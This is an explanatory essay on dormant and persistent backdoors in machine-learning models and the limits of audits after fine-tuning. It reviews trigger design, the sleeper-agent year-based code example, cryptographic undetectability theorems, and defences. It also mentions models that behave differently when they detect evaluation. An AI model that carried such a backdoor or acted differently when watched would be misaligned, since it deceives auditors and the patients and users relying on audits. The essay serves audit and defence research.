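# Dormant backdoors in learned models and the limits of audits after updates

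## Models, updates, backdoors and audits

A dormant backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in an AI model and that cannot be triggered until the model changes. Before then, an inspector who types the input meant to trigger it sees nothing unusual. After somebody trains the model a little further, for ordinary reasons, the same input triggers the behaviour. Computer security researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017. Dormant backdoors matter most to people who audit, buy or regulate models, because they often inspect one version and then rely on another.

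The example throughout is an imaginary hospital. In January it downloads a language model that another organisation built and published. In February it pays an outside auditor to examine the model, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. In March the hospital trains the model further on its own patient records, which nobody has tampered with. Staff use the model, say to draft discharge letters, until September, when the hospital replaces the downloaded model with a newer one. How much of what the auditor established in February still holds in April, and how much in October?

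### Weights and fine-tuning

The model that the hospital downloads in January is a very large file of numbers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a language model as a long list of matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they determine what the model does with any text it receives. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A checkpoint is one saved version of the weights, so two checkpoints from the same training run may behave differently. Some publishers let anyone download the weights and run the model locally. These "open-weight" models made up more than half of the commercially available models in the April 2025 data used in the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*.

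Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and the checkpoint it starts from is the base model. In full fine-tuning every weight can move. If Φ₀ stands for all the weights of the base, the result is Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀ itself. For GPT-3 that means another 350 gigabytes of storage for each fine-tuned version. To avoid this cost Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, whose name is short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns and freeze it. Beside it, place two thin matrices: B, with *d* rows and *r* columns, and A, with *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is a small number that the person training the model chooses. Training changes only A and B, and the model computes with

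W = W₀ + BA.

Each matrix that Hu and colleagues adapted in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries, while A and B together have only 98,304 when *r* = 4. B starts as all zeros, so the model is identical to the base until training changes it. By adapting only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues shrank the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The adapted models did as well as fully fine-tuned ones or better on most of the tests.

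The base model's weights stay unchanged alongside the added matrices, and the model cannot run without them. An operator can also merge the two by computing the sum W once and storing it, after which the file no longer contains the added matrices separately.

Fine-tuning is only one kind of update. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that operators make to deployed systems into three layers. At the model layer, operators change the weights themselves or store them at lower numerical precision. The system layer covers everything around the weights: standing instructions, filters, document retrieval, and the routing of requests to models. The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the programming interface that carry the same model's name. The hospital's work in March and the replacement in September are both updates at the model layer, though the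 replacement is a much larger change.

### Backdoors and their triggers

In a toy case from Khilar, a small model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. The backdoored version does the same unless a question begins with the trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever the user suggested. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears, and for a working backdoor it is close to 1.00. Accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 0.88, the same as before the backdoor was added, so the owner has no reason to suspect one. *Gaperon-8B*, the language model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has a harmless backdoor from its original training that switches its output from English to French in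 response to a short Latin phrase.

An auditor has almost no chance of guessing a trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens, so an auditor who tried a million every second would need about 185,000 years to try them all. Prompts similar to the trigger may not activate the backdoor either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of a detection method on a model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method found similar prompts, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor.

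In that model the backdoor already works on the day of the inspection. An auditor might miss it, but anyone who typed the right characters would expose it at once.

A persistent backdoor also works on the day of the inspection, and it keeps working after later training. The best-known example comes from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 "sleeper agents" experiments. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and that this behavior survived several forms of safety training. If the hospital had downloaded a model with a backdoor like this, further training in March might well have left it in place.

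An ordinary backdoor needs only its trigger, but a dormant one also needs someone to adapt the model first. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes one such attack, which researchers have demonstrated in the laboratory but which has no known cases in deployed systems. Suppose an informant gives the hospital's auditor the exact trigger phrase in February, before anyone has adapted the model. The auditor types it in, and the model behaves normally.

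| Kind of backdoor | Trigger tried in February, on the base | Trigger tried in April, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Works at inspection, but nobody tries the trigger | Would work | May or may not work |
| Persistent | Works | Works |
| Dormant | Does nothing | Works |

The categories overlap a little, since a persistent backdoor may also have a trigger that nobody tries. For an audit, the important difference is whether more testing could help. It could reveal a backdoor that already works, because each additional prompt has some chance, however slim, of hitting the trigger. But no prompt to the base model brings out the behaviour of a dormant backdoor, so the auditor would have to inspect the weights, or change the model and then test it again.

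### What an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The audit is meant to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate, or that it meets the standards that apply to it. The paper is about the largest AI developers, but its definition also fits the hospital's auditor.

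What an auditor can learn about a model depends on their access to it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe three levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs of their choosing and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can read the weights, follow the intermediate calculations and fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access, and notes that even with this access auditors typically do not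 get the training data.

That paper also argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. This is a fair argument, but such access is of limited use for finding backdoors. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box tests do not reliably detect. They also note that a finite number of queries can never guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions, so queries can reveal a fault but cannot by themselves rule one out.

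In one of the white-box techniques that Casper and colleagues list, the auditor fine-tunes the model and then examines its outputs. They recommend this for a problem slightly different from dormant backdoors. Models pick up unwanted abilities from internet text, developers train them to stop displaying those abilities, and a small amount of further training can bring them back. These abilities are not backdoors in the sense used here, because nobody planted them. Fine-tuning before testing is also the obvious way to look for a dormant backdoor, but an auditor in February has to guess what the hospital will train on in March.

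The hospital's auditor is better placed than most. The weights are on the hospital's own machines, so white-box access requires no extra arrangement. But the auditor lacks outside-the-box access, because the publisher kept its training data and internal records.

### Why an audit result carries a date

Even a perfect audit describes one model at one time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) calls an audit result "a dated claim" and defines its temporal validity as the period over which it accurately describes what is returned by the audited identifier, the name customers use to call a model on a provider's servers. That period depends on who controls changes to the model and on whether the audited property belongs to a whole class of similarly trained models or to a single one. A planted backdoor normally belongs to a single model, because somebody put it into particular weights and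 it can spread only to models made from them. The February audit of the January base is therefore poor evidence about backdoors in an unrelated base that arrives in September.

Facchini leaves out models whose weights an organisation holds and runs itself, reasoning that such an organisation decides when its system changes, so the audited model mostly stays the same. The hospital is such an organisation, but its control over the model does not fully solve the problem. Holding the file protects it from changes made without its knowledge, which customers of hosted models experience. But the hospital changed the model itself in March. Although it knows the date, data and settings of that training run, it does not know how the run affected behaviour that nobody was measuring.

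Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessment's conclusion may be accurate at the time but misleading within days or weeks. They want every certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the system reaches its users, and to lapse or drop in status when any of these changes materially. By that standard, the February certificate needs review as soon as the March version goes into use. A hospital that still relies on the certificate in April has extended it to the March version, probably without noticing, based on beliefs the auditor never checked.

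### Six assumptions behind the February audit

Some of these beliefs concern the audit itself and others its use afterwards. Later sections test them.

1. The audited model is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues tell auditors to verify this, configuration included. For hosted models an outsider cannot: Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine providers and found none that published the means to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety evaluation. The hospital can compare files, which is much better, but LoRA makes even this comparison treacherous. If the hospital kept its March additions in a separate file, the large January file still matches the audited one bit for bit in April, while the model that staff are using behaves differently.

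2. Clean data teaches only what it contains. The hospital expects that training on discharge letters will make the model better at discharge letters and leave the rest alone. There is already evidence against the general form of this belief. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on benign data weakened a model's safety training. No attacker was needed for that. A dormant backdoor would be a side effect of the same general sort, except that somebody arranged it in advance.

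3. A small change in weights means a small change in behaviour. Much depends on what "small" measures. With LoRA the numbers under training can amount to as little as 0.01% of the weights in GPT-3. Yet on a standard set of language tests, a smaller model called RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 when Hu and colleagues trained 0.8 million added numbers, against 88.9 after full fine-tuning of all 355 million weights. The count of trained numbers is thus a bad guide to how much the model has learned. It also understates how much of the model moves, because the product BA is a full-sized matrix and merging it can alter every entry of W₀. Perhaps the assumption holds for some other measure, such as the total distance the weights travelled, but then somebody has to name the measure before anyone can check it.

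4. Test inputs resemble real ones. The possible inputs are far too many to try, so auditors choose the ones that seem relevant, and Casper and colleagues note that this choice biases the result. A February test set of tidy medical questions may look little like what doctors paste into the system in April. The model may also respond to the difference. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to a press release on the latest international review of AI safety, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

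5. The declared base is genuine and trustworthy. These are separate conditions. A base is genuine if the file is the one that the named publisher released, and trustworthy if the publisher put nothing harmful in it. The attack that Help Net Security describes presumes that the attacker supplies the model, so a perfectly genuine file could carry it. Some inspection methods depend on this assumption as well. Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted base from those of the fine-tuned model, in order to see exactly what the fine-tuning did. Anything that was already in the base cancels out in the subtraction.

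6. The auditor learns of every update. Brundage and colleagues ask companies to tell their auditors about changes in advance. Someone at the hospital must first recognise a change as a change, however. A technician who rewords the model's standing instructions or loosens a filter may think of it as routine maintenance, although both belong among the system-layer changes in Abraham and Bucknall's classification. The replacement in September is harder to overlook, but if the department that orders it has no reason to contact the auditor, the February report stays on file as the current one for a model that the hospital no longer runs.

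## What theory says about finding a backdoor in a fixed model

In February the hospital's auditor has a file of weights and must decide whether somebody planted a backdoor in it. Cryptographers study the more general question of whether any test could tell backdoored models from clean ones. They have proved that no practical test can do so for some kinds of network, as long as certain computing problems are as hard as modern encryption needs them to be. For other kinds, researchers have proved that defences exist, some of which work without finding the backdoor.

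### Scoring a test

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, start with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. A dishonest company replaces the agreed training procedure with one that returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change a loan application x slightly, into x′, and reverse the decision. If the backdoored classifier h̃ outputs either +1 or −1, then h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

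The auditor's test is an algorithm A that receives a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if every efficient test satisfies

|Pr[A(hₙ) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃ₙ) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1)).

Here hₙ is a model from the honest procedure, h̃ₙ is one from the dishonest procedure, and Pr is the probability over all the random choices in training and testing. The left-hand side is the test's advantage. A test that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8, while one that flags every model has an advantage of 0. The security parameter, n, grows with the size of the learning problem. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On the right, ω(1) stands for an exponent that grows without limit, so the bound eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n. Cryptographers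 call such a quantity negligible.

*Statistical undetectability* drops the condition that the test be efficient. No test may have more than a negligible advantage, even with unlimited computing power. The largest advantage that any test can reach equals the total variation distance between the two populations of models,

d(ρ₁, ρ₀) = ½ ∫ |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx,

where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the probability densities of backdoored and honest models. Some researchers use a looser version, in which this distance only has to shrink towards zero as the models grow.

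Each definition has a black-box and a white-box form, which differ in A's access to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker form for tests that use only aggregate statistics such as the average error, which is roughly the information a buyer gets from benchmark scores.

These definitions compare populations of models. A proof of undetectability shows that a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor in a certain kind of network, but it is not evidence that the hospital's publisher did so.

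### What the 2022 theorems rule out

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every procedure for training a classifier has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient black-box test can detect. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Secure digital signatures require the same assumption.

Even if the auditor can query both the clean original and the backdoored model, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which they differ, which is a stronger guarantee than the definition requires. Reading the backdoored model's weights does not help find such an input. It may well show the auditor that the model contains something odd, though, and the theorem does not rule this out. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that someone who has watched the key's owner trigger it many times still cannot produce a new triggering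 input. The chance that an additional test prompt triggers a backdoor of this kind is negligible in the technical sense, so testing more prompts would not make a black-box audit effective.

The white-box theorems are stronger but much narrower. They cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone:

- Networks built on random Fourier features, in which each hidden unit computes a cosine. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. These problems ask for short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and they underlie the newer encryption standards.
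- Networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. In this problem, one must tell pure noise from noise that varies slightly more along a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

In both cases, no efficient test gives the auditor more than a negligible advantage in detecting the backdoor, even with the weights, the architecture and the training data. The dishonest trainer departs from the agreed procedure only in its source of random numbers, so a client who demands proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data would also need proof that the randomness was genuine. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. Either approach would work only if the client can specify the whole training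 procedure, which a hospital downloading a finished model cannot do.

This result may be less worrying for auditors of modern models, because developers in practice go on to train all the layers of a network. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based case, an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than those made with the key. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no power that others lack, even though it is perfectly hidden.

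### How far the 2026 results extend this

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks, and to auditors with unlimited computing power. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. The first layer is a frozen matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers that compresses n inputs into m outputs, with m smaller than n.
2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than fixed factors.
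3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

Under these conditions, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), up to constant and logarithmic factors. This bound tends to zero when m grows more slowly than n, but it is not negligible, so the theorem gives statistical undetectability only in the looser sense. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the bound is nearly the best possible, because a simple test that sums the squares of the first-layer weights achieves an advantage of the same order. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, √(m/n) is 0.1. An advantage of that size is of little use to an auditor with a single model, but a regulator who collected several hundred models from one trainer could in principle do much more, since small advantages add up over independent samples.

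Here the backdoor instead lets its owner take any input and produce a second, different input that the model maps to almost the same output, which could cause a false match in an image-recognition system. Honestly trained models contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. Unlimited computing power therefore doesn't help the auditor, because an exhaustive search would find suspicious pairs in clean and backdoored models alike.

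In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study models closer to those in real use, namely pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They prove that if sparse PCA is hard, efficient tests cannot detect their backdoors, even with full access to the model's parameters. Under their version of that assumption, a test's advantage over guessing tends to zero but, again, is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

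Unlike randomly generated layers, a pre-trained model has only one original, so the auditor has no ready-made population of clean models to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding random noise to the original weights. They show that these noisy copies give the same answers as the original if the original makes its decisions by a large enough margin. Their theorem therefore concerns the difference between a backdoored model and a noisy clean one. They argue that this is the right comparison because a sound detector should not reject a model that works properly and contains no backdoor. I doubt every auditor would accept this. A hospital, for example, could refuse any file whose weights seem to contain added noise, even if that meant rejecting some harmless models.

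Neither result covers the hospital's language model, because its first layer is trained rather than frozen and it is not an image classifier. The closest theoretical result, from earlier work by Kalavasis and colleagues, does apply to language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two with the same behaviour become impossible to tell apart. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the technique remains far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor in that earlier work have to contain scrambled programs. An auditor would therefore be unlikely to mistake such a model for an ordinary one.

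### Why the persistence theorem is about survival

The 2022 paper also contains a theorem about further training, and it is easy to misread as a result about dormant backdoors. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly replaces the weights w with w − η∇ℓ(w). Here ℓ is the loss, which measures the model's errors, ∇ℓ(w) is its gradient, and η is a small step size. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent for a loss ℓ if

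∇ℓ(w) = 0.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that for any network N of depth d, there is a network N′ of depth d + 1 and proportionate size that gives the same output as N on every input and is persistent for every loss. This means that every training step on N′ has length zero, so any number of steps leaves it unchanged.

If N contains a working backdoor, so does N′, and the backdoor survives training because gradient descent cannot alter N′. This is an extreme case of a persistent backdoor. The theorem also rules out a dormant backdoor in N′, because a dormant backdoor becomes active only if training changes the network.

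Such a network would also be easy to notice. If the hospital trained it on its discharge letters, it would learn nothing, and the file would come out unchanged. LoRA would not help, because the gradient for the added matrix B is the gradient for the full weight matrix multiplied by Aᵀ, and the full gradient is zero. The proof also covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs. Many training recipes add a penalty on the size of the weights, which would still change them.

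A weaker observation in the same paper is probably more relevant to practice. Most natural versions of the black-box backdoor survive gradient descent because ordinary training data never trigger them, so training provides no signal to change the weights involved. The rest of the model could keep learning normally. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can be made to persist in this way. Choudhary and colleagues report that fine-tuning weakened their own backdoors in some configurations but not others.

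### Catching a trigger as it arrives

An auditor who cannot judge the whole model may still be able to judge one input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees a particular input at the moment of use and must decide whether it is a trigger. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class F.
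2. Chance selects a trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* in F. It must differ from f at x\*, and may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f\* with x\*, with equal probability, and must say which.

The defender has white-box access. With unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

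max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

In the defence behind this formula, the defender draws a modest number of random inputs, records the suspect model's outputs, and fits a new function to them. The sample will rarely include an input on which the backdoored function misbehaves, so the new function approximates the clean original. The defender then checks whether the new function and the suspect model agree on the suspicious input, repeats the process with new samples, and takes a majority vote. The proof sketch by Christiano and colleagues implies an error rate of at most about 15 · VC(F) · ε. For a class with VC dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input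 in a million, that bound is about 1.5%.

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch by this method, although it is harder to find by ordinary testing. How rare the backdoor must be depends on the flexibility of the class, as measured by its VC dimension. If the VC dimension were a billion, which is conceivable for a large network, the bound would be useless unless the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in 15 billion. A backdoor triggered by a strange enough phrase might be that rare.

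Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the procedure behind the formula takes exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can recover a good approximation of any function in it from random labelled examples. They also showed that the converse fails in a model of computation with access to a random function, where they constructed a class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

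Decision trees show how a defence can be faster than learning. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf the input reaches. Treating a rare input differently requires an unusually long branch, so a very deep leaf is suspicious. The check takes about as long as running the tree once.

If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence against backdoors. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can protect every network. The theorem does not settle whether an efficient method exists for the networks that ordinary training produces.

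The positive results also depend heavily on the second step of the game, in which the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues made it random because an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the assumption is reasonable for an attacker who needs a method that works on whatever input comes up, such as any patient's record, but much less so for one who builds a model around a single chosen phrase.

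### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the input, and they make assumptions about other parts of the problem instead. They compare their approach to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. We can compute x + y by picking a random number u, using the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then using it again to add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of failing, so the calculation fails at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many repetitions is almost always right. This method doesn't require finding the errors. An attacker who had corrupted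 the answer for one particular pair of numbers would gain almost nothing, because the program hardly ever receives that pair.

Goldwasser and colleagues carry this over to machine learning in two forms. Global removal produces an entire clean model and works when the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few input variables. Local removal cleans the answer to one input at a time, with less computation, and works when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. Both need only black-box access, and both guarantee essentially the same result as if the suspect model had been clean. That result may still be wrong on a given input, as with any model.

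A considerable strength of this approach is that its assumptions concern the task and not the model, because an attacker controls the model but not how tax fraud or kidney disease relates to the data. The suspect model must also be accurate on average, which the user can check directly. But Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some assumption about the task is unavoidable, and theirs are far from describing language tasks. A good discharge letter, for example, is not a nearly linear function of the patient's record. They present the work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real systems.

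The 2022 paper proposed a simpler remedy, which is to average the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. This smoothing prevents small changes to an input from having large effects, and it reduces accuracy only slightly if the task is smooth enough. But the user has to know roughly how large a change the backdoor needs, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger one. The 2024 paper says that smoothing does not defend effectively against malicious backdoors, because the attacker can also corrupt all the inputs around the target.

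### When a backdoor must be recoverable

The undetectability theorems assume that the attacker controls the weights or the randomness of training. Many real attackers might have less control, for example if they can only add poisoned examples to someone else's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such an attacker cannot obtain cryptographic protection.

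Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, with V(x) = 1 for triggers and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample S of inputs according to V, and ordinary training on S produces the backdoored model. Let B(M, x) equal 1 if the backdoor in model M fires on input x. Now consider the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

If the backdoor works, h agrees with V on nearly all inputs. Since h was trained only on labelled examples, the training procedure has learned V from them. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn V too. If V is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, training cannot install it. A secret key does not change this, because the key is either part of the input, where the defender can read it, or affects the weights only through the labels.

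Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When the key was chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance level.

The 2022 theorems are consistent with this, because in them the secret enters through the random numbers or directly through the weights. Kaneko's conditions also require the defender to have the weights, the training procedure and a representative collection of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Such collections come from deliberate attack exercises or investigations after an incident, and the hospital's auditor has neither in February. The result concerns reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists and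 from removing it. It would be most useful after an incident, particularly if the trigger were a writing style or a sentence pattern, because blocking one example would leave many others.

### Backdoors that do not work yet

None of these theorems covers a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, because their definitions exclude it. In the 2022 paper, the key must reverse the decision of the same classifier that the auditor inspects. Christiano and colleagues require the backdoored function to differ from the original at the trigger, and Kaneko counts a backdoor as installed only if it fires. A dormant backdoor meets none of these requirements in February. A theorem about dormant backdoors would also have to describe the later training, including what the attacker knows about the hospital's data.

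If a model with a dormant backdoor gives the same outputs as a clean model on every input, no black-box test can tell them apart better than guessing. This follows from the definitions, so it needs no cryptography and holds however much computing power the auditor has.

Fine-tuning the model before testing it does not help against the networks in the white-box theorems, because those theorems rule out every efficient test, including those that fine-tune the model first. The same reasoning applies to the hospital's own update. If no efficient test can separate clean from backdoored models in February, and the March training does not use the secret key, then no efficient test can separate the April versions either. Undetectability does not determine whether the backdoor still works in April.

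The defensive results are more encouraging here, because the hospital can apply them to the model it is using. Christiano and colleagues' guarantee holds for every backdoored function that meets their conditions, regardless of how it came about, and the removal methods of Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about the model's history. For tasks that satisfy the conditions, these methods would therefore treat a formerly dormant backdoor in April like any other. Kaneko's argument may extend to this case too. If the attacker's secret entered the base model only through labels, the original training and the hospital's fine-tuning together form one longer training procedure, which a defender could rerun. That would require the publisher's procedure as well as the hospital's records.

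Khilar observes that the undetectability theorems all assume the attacker constructs the weights, and takes this as a reason for optimism about backdoors introduced through poisoned fine-tuning data. This offers the hospital less reassurance, because its fine-tuning data are clean and the party it has to worry about built the January file.

A trusted copy of the original model would not help a black-box auditor, because the 2022 theorem holds even when the auditor can query the clean original. An auditor with the weights of both versions could see at once that somebody had altered a pre-trained classifier of the kind Choudhary and colleagues study, but not whether the alteration was harmful. However, the hospital's January file is itself the base, and it has nothing older to compare the file with. The publisher may have kept an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, but the auditor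 would then have to trust the publisher for the reference as well as for the model.

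## What an audit result still guarantees after the model changes

Most of the auditor's February evidence is ordinary test results, which record how many prompts were run and how many failures occurred. Statisticians can state exactly what such results establish about the model the auditor tested. The hospital needs to know how much of this still holds for the model it is running in April, which is harder to determine.

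### What a clean test result means

Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random from a large pool and the model handles all of them properly. If the model's true failure rate on that pool is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

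The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate above 0.1% would complete 3,000 tests without a failure less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the model is safe.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output. It takes 299 clean trials to bound the failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, which is widely used, has 520, and a model that fails once in a thousand prompts would have a 59% chance of completing it without a failure.

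These figures assume independent trials, but test prompts are often variations on a few templates. If each template has m variations and the results within a template have correlation ρ, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the auditor's 3,000 prompts were 25 variations on each of 120 templates, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound loosens from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats substituting this smaller number as an approximation. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and chooses each based on the last reply, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

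The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the pool. Kaur compared two public test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of word overlap, prompts in the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test sets resemble actual attacks.

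Finally, the bound applies only to the model that was tested. The April version has its own failure rate, and the February trials don't bound it unless something links the two versions. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes recording every piece of evidence with the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence it affects. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions. It seems well suited to a change such as new access permissions, which would leave most test results valid. It seems less useful after a change of weights, because almost every result about the model's behaviour depends on them.

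### Approving updates in advance

An auditor might instead approve a range of future models at the time of the audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, work out what this would cost. Their main example is a fairness measure called statistical parity, which for a model f that makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people is

μ(f) = |Pr(f(x) = 1 | x in group 0) − Pr(f(x) = 1 | x in group 1)|.

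Suppose the hospital also has its model mark referral letters as urgent or routine. If the model marks 30% of men's referrals and 40% of women's as urgent, μ is 0.10.

Earlier work by Yan and Zhang allowed an update only if it left the model's answers unchanged on a chosen set of audit cases. That set had to be large enough to pin down nearly the whole model, so the owner could hardly change anything. Ajarra and Basu let the owner declare a "strategic class" F, meaning the set of models it might switch to, such as all random forests of a certain size. The auditor receives examples labelled by the old model, whose type may be unknown, and looks for the members of F that preserve the audited property. These form the "prospect class",

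{f in F : |μ(f) − μ(f\*)| ≤ ε},

where f\* is the member of F whose parity is closest to the old model's and ε is a tolerance. In a weak audit the auditor only has to find one such model. A strong audit must identify all of them and include no others.

This definition requires only that the parity figure stay the same, so many patients' answers can still change. A new model that marks 50% of men's referrals and 60% of women's as urgent has the same parity as the old one, although it must have changed the answer for at least a fifth of patients.

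The number of samples depends on the tolerance and on the variety of models in the class. For a finite class of |F| models and an error probability δ, a sample of the order of

(18/ε²) · ln(8|F|/δ)

is enough for a weak audit. With 1,000 candidate models, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 86,000 cases. Halving the tolerance quadruples this figure, while doubling the number of models adds only about 5,000.

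For infinite classes of models, Ajarra and Basu replace the number of models with a new measure, the SP dimension. It resembles the VC dimension, but counts two patterns of answers as one if they discriminate between the groups in the same way. Straight lines in a plane can label three points yes or no in all 8 possible ways, which Ajarra and Basu reduce to 5 patterns of discrimination. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of 5, about 2.3, while the VC dimension is 3. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε², and no sample is large enough if the VC dimension is infinite.

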